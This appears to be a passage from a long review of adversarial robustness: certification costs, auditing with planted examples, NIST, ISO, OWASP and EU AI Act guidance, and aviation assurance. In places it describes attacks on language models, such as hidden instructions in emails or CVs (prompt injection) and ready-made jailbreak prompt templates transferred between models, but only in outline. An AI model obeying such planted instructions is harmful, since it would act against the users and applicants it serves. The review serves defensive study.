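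Adding these computing times together would be misleading, because they produce different things. Eighty hours of training and verification, spread over a million predictions, comes to about 0.3 seconds each. But the proofs cover only the test images, whereas smoothing computes a new certificate for every input that needs one. An office that checks 200 documents a day may have time for that, but a car that processes many frames a second doesn't.

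Published scores can also reflect how much computing the developers had. Brau and colleagues report that one leading CIFAR-10 network, with a robust accuracy of 74%, was trained on 300 million generated images and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The certified network at 8/255, which scored 35.84%, took about four hours to train on part of one graphics processor. The gap between the two scores may therefore reflect the difference in computing as well as the difference in technique.

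### A shared framework

Cullen and colleagues complain that papers on certification rarely compare such demands in enough detail for a practitioner to choose. They want researchers to agree on a common framework that covers the resources needed, the computing time and how far the work can run in parallel. Running work in parallel matters because the total amount of computation can be a poor guide to waiting time. Smoothing needs a great many predictions, but a company can split them across any number of processors, each of which only needs enough memory for the model. Computing interval bounds usually takes a single pass, but it needs so much memory that it limits the size of the network.

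People who think fair comparisons are possible cite the verification competition VNN-COMP as proof, since it prescribes the computers and measures both success and running time. But it leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods. It also compares programs that verify given networks, so its results don't show developers how best to produce a robust network. A wider competition would have to set the same task and total computing budget for every team, and let each team choose its own technique.

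Results measured on one kind of hardware might not transfer to another. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) measured the energy per prediction on robots whose networks imitate the sparse firing of nerve cells. The first protective layer used extra energy. Adding two more made PGD attacks less successful and reduced energy use, because they made the network's activity sparser. Ordinary networks on ordinary processors may well show no such saving.

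### What the attacks cost

A defence can also be judged by how much effort it demands of the attacker. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) did this for classifiers built from decision trees. Its training method accounts for how hard each feature of an input is to change, whereas a norm would treat all features alike. A successful attack on the best model took 10.6 times as much effort as one on a model trained in the ordinary way. Some of the models were also more accurate than one trained against an ℓ∞ budget, and raised fewer false alarms.

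For language models, which have no natural norm, the attacker's effort may be the most useful common measure. Evaluators usually allow a fixed number of queries and report how many attacks succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the attacker's arithmetic operations instead, since one query can take far more computing to prepare than another. Attacks that use gradients needed much more computing against larger models, but model size gave little protection against ready-made prompt templates, which need little computing. Attackers could also reduce the computing needed by developing a prompt on a smaller model and using it on the larger one. Within a single model, the computing needed varied up to about fivefold between types of harm.

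Some models that looked robust by number of queries did badly on this measure. For the email assistant, a supplier's claim that it withstands 1,000 queries means little unless the supplier also states how the attackers prepared them. The amount of computing doesn't capture all of an attacker's effort either, because a person can write a clever email with almost no computing.

### Choosing a network by racing

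A developer with many candidate networks may only need to know which is the most robust. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, found a way to answer this with much less verification. The method works like a race:

1. For each network, sort the test images by the gap between its two highest scores, smallest first. A small gap suggests that the image lies near a decision boundary, where a proof is likely to fail.
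2. Verify every network on the first image in its list.
3. Drop every network that has fewer proofs than the leader.
4. Repeat with the next image until the images run out. If several networks are still level, pick one at random.

König tested this on 31 networks for handwritten digits and 27 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images each and up to an hour per check. Verifying every network on every image took 1,381 hours for the digits and 558 for CIFAR-10. Racing took 12.8 and 13.2 hours, 108 and 42 times faster, and picked a network with the highest certified accuracy both times. On CIFAR-10 the images had to be sorted, because the same race with images in random order always ended with a worse network.

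The task was easier than it sounds because the networks differed widely in robustness. Twelve of the digit networks and fifteen of the CIFAR-10 networks had no provably robust images, so they were easy to eliminate. Some digit networks were robust on all 100 images, so no other network could score higher. A race between networks of similar quality would probably save less time and go wrong more often.

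The race also compares models only on certified accuracy. It would drop model A as soon as B had a single proof, which suits a buyer who needs proofs but not one who wants the highest accuracy under likely attacks. A developer can set a minimum clean accuracy before the race, and should fully verify the winner afterwards on new images.

### Auditing with planted examples

Averages over a test set say little about a model's weakest points. Jung and Szyller propose finding them with canaries, which are training examples that an auditor plants on purpose. They adapted the idea from audits of privacy protection. The main version works as follows:

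1. Train a reference network with the defence.
2. Use it to pick the 1% of training images that seem easiest to push across a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 this is 500 images.
3. Replace the label of each with the reference network's second choice, which is wrong.
4. Train a new network with the same defence on the altered data.
5. Take the planted images for which the new network gives the false label, and search for a change within the budget that restores the true one.

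They tried this on three forms of adversarial training: the standard method by Mądry's team, TRADES, and MART, which puts more weight on images the network gets wrong. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Method | Robust accuracy | False labels learned | Restored, of those learned | Restored, of all planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61% |
| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71% |
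| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63% |

With the standard method, ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified test images, compared with 91.10% for the planted ones. Jung and Szyller conclude that the usual evaluation misses systematic failures. They also think the audit distinguishes defences better, because the three methods have similar robust accuracies but different restoration rates.

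Both conclusions need care because the audit does the opposite of an ordinary attack. It turns wrong answers back into right ones, on images chosen for being near a boundary. Jung and Szyller ran a control with 500 similar images that kept their true labels. The network gave the second-choice answer to 23.8% of these, and in 99% of those cases a small change restored the true label. Planting therefore made mistakes more common, but no easier to reverse than ordinary ones.

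The differences between the methods also depend on the denominator. TRADES looks much better than the other methods when the results are given as a share of learned labels, but equal to the standard method when they are given as a share of all planted images.

Certified defences did better in the audit. Their certified radii were small where the networks were weak, as they should be. On a smoothed network, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones, and a network trained with provable bounds showed a similar drop. No attack succeeded within a certified radius.

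Choosing the planted images took 26 seconds and attacking them took 36, but the reference network needs a full training run, which took over an hour. An auditor also needs the training data and has to train the model again. The method therefore suits a developer comparing defences better than a customer who receives a finished model.

### What a comparable report should state

A buyer can compare two models only if both suppliers report the same basic facts. The right-hand column gives the minimum set of these facts for Melis and colleagues' certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

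| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows the whole network and can alter the pixels of the finished image |
| Budget | 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm |
| Clean accuracy | 53.69% of all test images |
| Lower bound | 35.84% of all test images certified, with α,β-CROWN and up to 1,000 seconds per image |
| Upper bound | 36.69% of all test images correct under attack |
| Attacks tried | AutoAttack |
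| Cost | About 4 hours of training and 10 of verification on part of an A100 graphics processor, plus the training of the first network |
| Untested conditions | Stickers, rotation, other norms, bad weather, other cameras |

For the email assistant, a supplier would replace the budget with a description of the texts an attacker may send and the effort allowed for writing them. If a supplier leaves out the lower bound, the buyer should assume it is zero. If the supplier leaves out the accuracy under attack, the only upper bound left is clean accuracy.

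## What guidance do practitioners have, and how do they choose?

A buyer with comparable reports from two suppliers still has to decide what kind of defence and evidence the product needs. Published guidance can list the available techniques, link each one to the attacks it counters, or recommend one for a described use, such as an aircraft neural network with five inputs. Lists are common, and several documents also link techniques to attacks, but recommendations for a described use are rare. The complaint that practitioners have no guidance is therefore largely right about choosing a technique, though too broad as a general claim.

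### NIST's taxonomy and its successor

The American taxonomy became final in March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers defeated many of the proposed defences against adversarial examples, then name three classes that have "proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. They note that each has drawbacks in accuracy, coverage or computing.

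The list is a good starting point, but it could mislead someone who treats the three techniques as alternatives, because a developer who chooses verification still needs a way to train a network that will pass. The taxonomy also attributes the extra computing for all three to training, but verification happens after training, and smoothing needs most of its computing when the model is in use. The passage on verification names *Reluplex* and four other programs, but not α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

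Vassilev's team suggest comparing options by Pareto optimality. A developer can discard an option if another is better on one property and no worse on the rest. In the CIFAR-10 figures given earlier, at about 8/255, the TRADES network with the highest weight on robustness had 81.72% clean accuracy and 50.64% accuracy under attack. The leading adversarially trained network has 93.6% and 75.28%, against a stronger attack, so a developer can discard the TRADES network. The certified network, with 57.19% clean accuracy, is also worse than the leading network on both properties. But 35.49% of its answers are both correct and proved, while the leading network has no proofs, so a developer would keep it if certified accuracy counts as a third property.

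The method rules out poor options but doesn't show which of the remaining ones to choose. Each property added to the comparison makes it harder to rule out any option, and Vassilev and colleagues mention that fairness and the ability to explain a model's answers can also suffer when developers optimise for robustness. They leave it to each organisation to decide which properties matter most for its system. They write that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" the question of how organisations should make decisions in light of the known attacks and defences.

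Some guidance is specific to particular kinds of model. Organisations that deploy quantized models, which store numbers at lower precision to fit on small devices, should monitor them continuously, because lower precision can reduce robustness. Adversarial training may become too expensive for models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, as the number of combinations grows.

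NIST published a draft of the next edition, Special Publication 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. The draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, is open for comment until 18 December. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and defences against them, and has a new index of these attacks. This makes it more relevant to the email assistant than to the road-sign classifier. But its stated purpose, like that of the 2025 edition, is to inform "future practice guides", so advice on choosing is still to come.

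Another NIST project, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is closer to everyday management. The preliminary draft, from December, arranges its guidelines by the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. More than 6,500 people contributed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but reactions were mixed. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni objected that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. A list of outcomes can help a company check that it has forgotten nothing, but an engineer still has to find a technique that achieves each one.

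NIST's June 2026 advice to keep attacking and updating a system after release applies whichever defence a company has chosen, so it doesn't help with the initial choice either.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series devoted to the robustness of neural networks. It has three parts:

- Part 1, a technical report of 31 pages that ISO/IEC (2021) published in March 2021, gives background on existing methods of assessment.
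- Part 2, a full standard since August 2023, covers formal methods.
- Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft. ISO/IEC members had finished voting on it by June 2026, but it was still a draft in September.

All three cover how to assess a network but not how to make it robust. They are also divided by method, so engineers have to know which method they want before they know which part to read.

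In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) have the engineer state a mathematical requirement and then use a verifier to check whether the system meets it. Of the several properties the engineer can require, the most relevant here is stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes within a defined domain.

The final draft by ISO/IEC (2022) comes close to making a recommendation for a particular kind of use. It "especially" recommends a stability criterion for networks that make decisions, such as classifiers, and warns against using one where small changes in the input should produce large changes in the output. For a fair comparison between networks, it requires that they have performed the same task and been checked for the same objective on the same domain. This advice helps an engineer choose which property to prove, but not decide whether a proof is worth having.

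The criterion has to hold throughout the domain, not just on a set of test images. For the aircraft networks, an engineer can specify the domain as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Specifying it for camera images is much harder. One example in ISO/IEC's standard is faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically more than 70% visible, with the best results when the camera is level with the face. Verification requires numerical bounds, and "70% visible" is hard to translate into bounds on pixel values. In practice, developers of image classifiers prove stability in small regions around sample images, which is a much weaker result.

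Part 3 would be more useful for planning. The draft text by ISO/IEC (2025) has developers do the following:

1. Before development, list the disturbances that the system should withstand, and set a threshold for each, with written reasons. Developers may set a threshold later if they first need a baseline.
2. Test each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.
3. Check the network again if deployment changes its numerical precision or its software.
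4. Once it is in use, test it regularly on fresh data, more often where the risk is higher.

These are sensible rules, and the third would catch some of the damage that late changes to a network can do. But developers choose the thresholds themselves, so two road-sign classifiers could both meet the standard yet differ greatly in robustness. Some of the measures can't support an absolute threshold, so ISO/IEC advise using them only to compare models.

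The draft clause ends with two sentences on hostile inputs. Under it, developers can measure the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as the fast gradient sign method (a one-step attack) or PGD. A network's accuracy can be much higher against a one-step attack than against PGD, as it was in experiments by Mądry's team. A supplier could report only the one-step figure and still follow the draft. The clause also doesn't mention adaptive attacks.

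Elsewhere, the draft counts a network as robust if the estimated probability of failure is below a limit set in advance. This standard is reasonable for noise and bad weather, but not for attackers, who search for the rare failures.

### OWASP's catalogue

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* describes its AI Exchange as an open, collaborative collection of threats to AI systems and controls against them. The Exchange has contributed 50 pages to standards for the EU's AI Act and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security, so its guidance may reach companies that have never read it.

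*OWASP AI Exchange*, an article by the security company Snyk, describes how a team can use the Exchange to choose controls. The team first answers the questions in a decision tree, such as whether the system uses generative AI, who hosts the model, and whether its output triggers actions. The answers show which threats apply, and a table links each threat to controls. For the email assistant, the tree should lead to prompt injection, which OWASP's *2. Input threats* treats separately from ordinary evasion (getting a model to make a wrong decision).

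Practitioners use the tree to choose between threats, and then choose between the many defences the Exchange lists. A 321-page copy distributed by EXIN, an examination provider, lists five controls specific to evasion: handling suspicious inputs, choosing a robust model, adversarial training, distorting inputs, and a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. It also lists general controls, including query limits, human oversight and minimal permissions for the model.

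Some of these controls have better records than others. Distorting an input before the model receives it resembles several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. They also examined adversarial training and did not break it. Hiding the model's confidence scores, another control on the list, stops only some attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker can also work from the final answers alone, and that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A company that hides the scores should therefore also limit queries.

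OWASP has started to base its priorities on incidents. Earlier editions of its list of the ten main risks for language models relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, another security company, 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The new data can improve the ranking of risks, but they don't show which defence would have prevented the incidents.

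The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) takes a similar approach. Its 2021 report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* links threats to weaknesses and security controls. In 2023, ENISA added a layered framework that starts with ordinary cybersecurity and then covers AI-specific measures.

### Two attempts at a procedure

Researchers in France have proposed an actual sequence of steps. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, advise industrial developers to proceed as follows:

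1. Try to prove the network robust by formal verification.
2. If this is impossible or too expensive, test the network with adversarial attacks.
3. If the attacks succeed, improve the network with adversarial training or another defence.

They later qualify the order, recommending attacking the network first where a proof would take a lot of computing, because it is too early to verify a network that fails against known attacks. This is good advice for most image classifiers. On the road-sign networks in the 2026 competition, for example, a quick attack might have found many of the counterexamples without a verifier.

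The main weakness of the sequence is that the choice of training comes last. If a developer who needs proofs finds that the network fails and turns to adversarial training, they would probably return to the first step with a network that is more robust but still can't be verified, like the adversarially trained networks of Melis and colleagues. Before training, developers should decide whether they need proofs.

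A more basic fault is in the third step, where Khedher and colleagues list gradient masking as a defence, reasoning that an attacker who can't see the gradient will find it harder to craft adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues had shown six years earlier that gradient masking gives a false sense of security. An engineer who followed the sequence could therefore pick a defence that had already failed, test it with an ordinary attack and conclude that it worked. Khedher and colleagues left trials in real industrial projects to future work, so it isn't known how often this would happen.

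In *Improving Resilience And Robustness In Artificial Intelligence Systems Through Adversarial Training*, Brunner, Reif and Rejzek (2024) offer a decision tree, based on experiments, to help developers choose an attack for adversarial training or for what they call adversarial verification. The latter term is confusing because it means testing with strong attacks and involves no proof.

They ran 17 kinds of attack on image classifiers for four datasets, usually on 250 correctly classified images, and measured how often each attack succeeded and how long it took. On German road signs, PGD with an ℓ∞ limit fooled the classifiers on 96% to 99% of images, taking about 4 seconds per image. The one-step attack took under half a second but succeeded on only 54% to 62%. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's answers, succeeded on 92% to 94% but took around two minutes. The tree accounts for how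 much access the tester has to the model and leaves out attacks that often made images unrecognizable.

The tree is easy to use, but the evidence behind it is incomplete. Brunner and colleagues judged an attack suitable for training if it was fast and succeeded reasonably often. They didn't train networks on the attacks to find out which attacks improved robustness. They also compared attacks without stating a common perturbation budget, so a high success rate may partly reflect larger changes to the image.

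The table compares the documents by the kind of help they give.

| Document | Status | Techniques listed | Links to attacks | Advice for a described use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, taxonomy | Final, March 2025 | Defences | Yes | Brief remarks on some kinds of model |
| Vassilev and colleagues, successor | Draft, comments until 18 December 2026 | Defences, with a focus on agents | Yes | Left to future practice guides |
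| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 2 | Standard, August 2023 | Formal methods | No | Which property to prove |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 3 | Draft, vote closed | Statistical tests | Briefly | How to plan tests |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Open project | Defences | Yes | Which threats to consider |
| Khedher and colleagues | Conference paper, 2024 | Proofs, attacks and defences | In part | One sequence for all uses |
| Brunner and colleagues | Conference paper, 2024 | Attacks | Not applicable | Which attack to use |

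There is more specific advice for language-model agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss which of their design patterns, described earlier, suit an email assistant.

### What practitioners do

Four studies from 2020 to 2023 examined how companies deal with attacks on machine learning. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security specialists at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Twenty-five of the organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems and wanted guidance. The organisations worried most about the poisoning of training data, and much less about adversarial examples, which researchers have studied far more.

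In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues asked 15 practitioners to describe and draw the systems they worked on. Many confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, such as stolen passwords. They also considered the security of the whole workflow, whereas most research deals with a single model. Guidance that starts from a perturbation budget will therefore seem remote to many of its intended readers.

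Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in a 2023 study. Organisations had more defences if they had faced threats or expected to become a target. People who knew more about the subject also judged the threats differently. These are correlations in a sample of volunteers, but they suggest that companies respond to threats they have noticed and may overlook attacks they don't know about.

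The same year, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to learn why defences were missing. Their paper, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", takes its title from one participant's remark. They found three reasons: employers gave practitioners little motivation or training to deal with such attacks, practitioners couldn't assess the risk well enough to make a decision, and their organisations rewarded other goals.

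These studies are small, and all of them predate the widespread use of AI agents. A later survey, quoted by Cisco, whose staff helped write the 2025 taxonomy, is broader but less specific. It found that 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Organisations without such a process probably have not compared adversarial training with certified training.

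### Why the advice stops short

One explanation is that the evidence is too weak to support recommendations. NIST said of an earlier edition of its taxonomy that developers have no foolproof defence. Vassilev and colleagues add that many tasks have no algorithm with a security proof, so designing defences is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". They also say that papers routinely report results that can't be compared. Caution has proved wise in the past, since a guide that recommended any of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner examined would have been out of date by the end of 2017.

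The other explanation is that usable evidence exists but nobody has organised it for practitioners. Some findings have been stable for years: defences that work by hiding gradients fail, a one-step attack is a poor test, and a developer should measure a defence against attacks designed for it. Yet a procedure for industry recommended gradient masking in 2024, and a draft international standard offered the one-step attack without a warning in December 2025. More research wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because the necessary results were already published.

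The two explanations apply to different kinds of advice. Standards bodies already have enough evidence to tell practitioners which defences to avoid and which tests to run as a minimum. There is much less evidence for ranking the remaining techniques. Recommending adversarial training over certified training for a given product requires judging how likely a new attack is and how much a proof is worth, and published experiments don't settle either question.

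A standards body can reasonably leave the acceptable level of risk to the reader, because it depends on the use, and still give conditional advice. For example, a guide could recommend which technique to try first if a network has only a few inputs, or if there is time for a person to review a wrong answer.

Better guides would help organisations like the 25 that told Kumar's team they wanted guidance, but would do less about the lack of motivation that Mink's team found. Vassilev and colleagues observe that formal methods are so expensive that even in avionics and cryptography, where engineers have long known how to use them, they are mostly confined to applications where regulations require them.

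## Should rules name techniques or the results to be achieved?

If engineers mostly use expensive techniques where regulations require them, the wording of the requirement matters a lot. A technique-based rule for a road-sign classifier would require the developer to train it against PGD attacks. A result-based rule would require it, for example, to classify at least 40% of attacked test images correctly. An evidence-based rule would let the developer choose both the technique and the target result, but the developer would have to convince an assessor that the defences suit the use.

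### What each kind of rule does well

An inspector can check compliance with a rule that names techniques by reading the training records, without attacking the model. Under such a rule, a small firm knows what it has to do and roughly what that will cost, and it doesn't need a security specialist to choose among defences. The rule can also forbid practices known to fail, such as testing only with a one-step attack.

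A rule that names techniques may be out of date before it takes effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's robustness requirements first apply in December 2027. CaMeL, the best-known design for protecting an email assistant, appeared in 2025, after the Act had become law, so no list of techniques in the Act could have included it. A company can also use the required technique and still produce a poor model, like the small networks that gave the same answer to every image after PGD training.

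A result-based rule lets a company adopt a better method as soon as it appears. But the regulator must still choose how to measure the result, and that choice can determine which technique passes even if the rule names none. Suppose a rule requires 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Melis and colleagues trained for changes of 8/255, the adversarially trained one passes with 41.99% and the certified one fails with 36.69%. If the rule instead requires proofs for 35% of the images, the certified network passes with 35.84% and the adversarially trained one fails with about 0%.

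An evidence-based rule lets assessors consider the whole system. A company could argue that its email assistant doesn't need an especially robust model because the assistant can't send anything without the user's approval. The assessor could then ask how often tired users approve messages without reading them. Such a rule needs skilled assessors and honest authors, and a long document can hide a weak argument. An official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

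### What Article 15 requires

The main European rule is Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some products (Annex I) and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III). Lawmakers have postponed it until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

It doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety rules, but regulators have to take its requirements into account when they add AI to those rules. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, but a similar language model that ranks job applicants is. An applicant can hide instructions in a CV just as a stranger can hide them in an email.

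The article has five paragraphs:

1. A system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure these properties.
3. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.
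4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup plans.
5. The system must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

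The article thus names attacks but no particular defence against them. It also sets no numerical level, so it is a result-based rule that leaves the result to be defined elsewhere.

### Unclear terms and flexible measurements

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examined the Act's wording from both a legal and a machine learning standpoint. They point out that the Act divides the subject differently than researchers do. In the Act, "robustness" covers accidental problems, such as a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, while resistance to adversarial examples falls under "cybersecurity".

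The division affects how much a provider has to do. Nolte and colleagues interpret an "appropriate" level of robustness as "as resilient as possible", while a system only has to be "resilient" against attacks. A provider would then have a slightly stricter duty to deal with accidental faults than with attackers. They suggest this is because providers have more control over faults. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on a few words that no court has yet interpreted. In both cases the provider also has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain.

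Other terms are even vaguer. "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. It could refer to programming errors or to any weakness an attacker can exploit, and Nolte and colleagues favour the broader reading. "Consistent" performance could mean that accuracy varies little over time, but the Act doesn't specify how much variation is too much.

A provider has even more freedom in choosing how to measure robustness. Researchers often measure it as the drop in accuracy from ordinary inputs to altered ones, with a smaller drop counting as better. By this measure, the certified network in the example above is more robust than the adversarially trained one, because it loses 17 points under attack rather than almost 32. But the certified network gets fewer images right both with and without an attack. A network that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score, because altering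 the inputs would not change its accuracy.

Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can also look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Consider a system that flags cheating in exams, which counts as high-risk. If 10 of 1,000 students cheat and the system catches 9 of them without accusing anyone else, its accuracy is 99.9%. If the cheats learn to evade it, it catches none, but its accuracy is still 99.0%. A provider could truthfully declare that attacks lower accuracy by less than one point, although the system no longer detects any cheating. Nolte and colleagues mention the danger of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever metric looks best. They had no data on how providers behave because the requirements were too new.

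They also note that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. They propose assessing each component separately and combining the results. This would locate weak parts, but the experiments on combined defences showed that components that do well separately can fail together or interfere with one another, so an assessor would also have to attack the finished system.

### What the draft standards add

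The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, originally by 30 April 2025.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards should specify how providers select robustness measures, under what conditions they test them, and what evidence they keep. It doesn't call for a complete list of robustness techniques or a single way to measure robustness in every system. For cybersecurity, it recommends objectives for the whole system because defences inside the model may not be fully effective. It also notes that a document consisting only of recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity. The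 standards therefore have to set requirements without prescribing a technique.

Robustness was originally part of a draft called prEN 18229-2. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a Serbian catalogue entry with a stage date of May 2026, still lists that draft as "Accuracy and robustness" and describes high-level requirements that users adapt to their own sector. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as a standard on transparency, with accuracy in a separate Part 4. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project entry, work on a Part 5 about robustness began on 4 August 2026. The committee has apparently split the original draft and moved robustness to Part 5. The German entry doesn't list a draft of Part 5 yet, so a provider can't tell what it will require.

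The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes a provider through the following steps:

1. Describe where and how the system will operate and what needs protection.
2. Identify the weaknesses and threats that are specific to AI.
3. Decide which risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
4. Select measures against each kind of attack. For adversarial examples there are separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks.
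5. Test the system. There are clauses on what the attacker is assumed to know, on red teams and on acceptance criteria.
6. Document the circumstances, threats, measures and tests.

If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft therefore combines all three kinds of rule: it lists expected measures, is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether they work, and allows justified exceptions. The exception helps a small firm with an unusual system, but it could become a loophole if assessors accept weak justifications.

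The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". That definition alone would leave out many of the crude attacks that companies face, but the draft's broader definition of model evasion covers them. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

Public comment on the draft ended on 15 July 2026, according to its German entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, less than eleven months before the first requirements apply. The Commission must then approve the standard before it gives any legal presumption of conformity. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists one finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, but a company with well-run procedures can still have a model that is easy to fool.

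### Who writes the tests

Whoever writes these standards will strongly influence what counts as robust. If the acceptance criteria allow testing with only a one-step attack, many weak networks will pass. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) criticises how providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a similar complaint about the European committee. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't find out whom the experts represent. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the committee but don't draft the standards. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

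In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But she asked the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

Providers need to take part in writing standards, since they employ many of the people who know how these systems fail. The Commission can reject a weak standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one after its approval. But a reviewer who sees only the final text may not notice that the committee dropped a stricter test. Publishing the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations would make this easier to detect. Detection is especially important because the Act lets providers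 assess their own systems for most Annex III uses.

### How aviation does it

Aviation regulators combine required results with required evidence. The usual guidance for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets objectives that depend on how serious a failure would be, with 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. A developer can propose a different way to show that the software is safe, but has to convince the regulator that this way is just as good.

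Testing is the normal way to meet many of these objectives. The *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, allows a developer to replace some of the tests with proofs. To do so, the developer has to:

1. Write the requirement in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning.
2. Justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
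3. State and justify every assumption behind the proof.
4. Show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing they don't call for. Tests normally help with this by revealing which parts of the code never run.

The developer still has to run some tests on the actual hardware, because a proof about code can't reveal every problem with the processor. Airbus replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

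DO-333 thus sets rules for using a technique within a system that doesn't require it. It gives developers a reason to use proofs, since each accepted proof reduces the number of tests they have to run, and it gives the authority a fixed list of things to check.

Neural networks fit this system poorly. Engineers can trace each part of ordinary code to a requirement, but they can't do this for a single weight in a network. A verifier can prove that an ACAS Xu network meets a requirement for a particular region of inputs, but the properties in the verification competition wouldn't be a complete set of requirements because they don't specify the right advisory in every situation. Current verifiers also sometimes give wrong answers, and they usually treat a network's calculations as exact, although the onboard computer rounds them.

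The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed what it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper for machine learning extends the usual checks on software to the training data, the training process and the trained model. The developer has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent them, and verify that the model is stable throughout them. The developer has to check the model again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. EASA doesn't require formal methods for any of this. In November 2025 it published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

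*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, tests formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Engineers can state useful properties of this network precisely, for example that a small change in the sensor readings causes only a small change in the estimate, or that more signs of wear never increase it. The report describes formal methods as promising but difficult to apply to large networks. Such properties would also be much harder to state for a network that has to recognize a runway in camera images.

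Other industries can't easily copy this arrangement. Aviation has few manufacturers, large development budgets and an authority with its own specialists. The AI Act covers providers of every size in many industries, and requiring a full safety argument from each would take far more assessors than there are. It would make more sense to require one only for systems whose failures could kill people.

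### Comparing two providers

Suppose two companies sell language models that rank job applicants. Company A has trained its model to ignore hidden instructions and reports that 20 of 1,000 test attacks succeeded. Company B has a separate copy of the model read each CV and return only a score from 1 to 10. The company guarantees that nothing in one CV can change another applicant's score.

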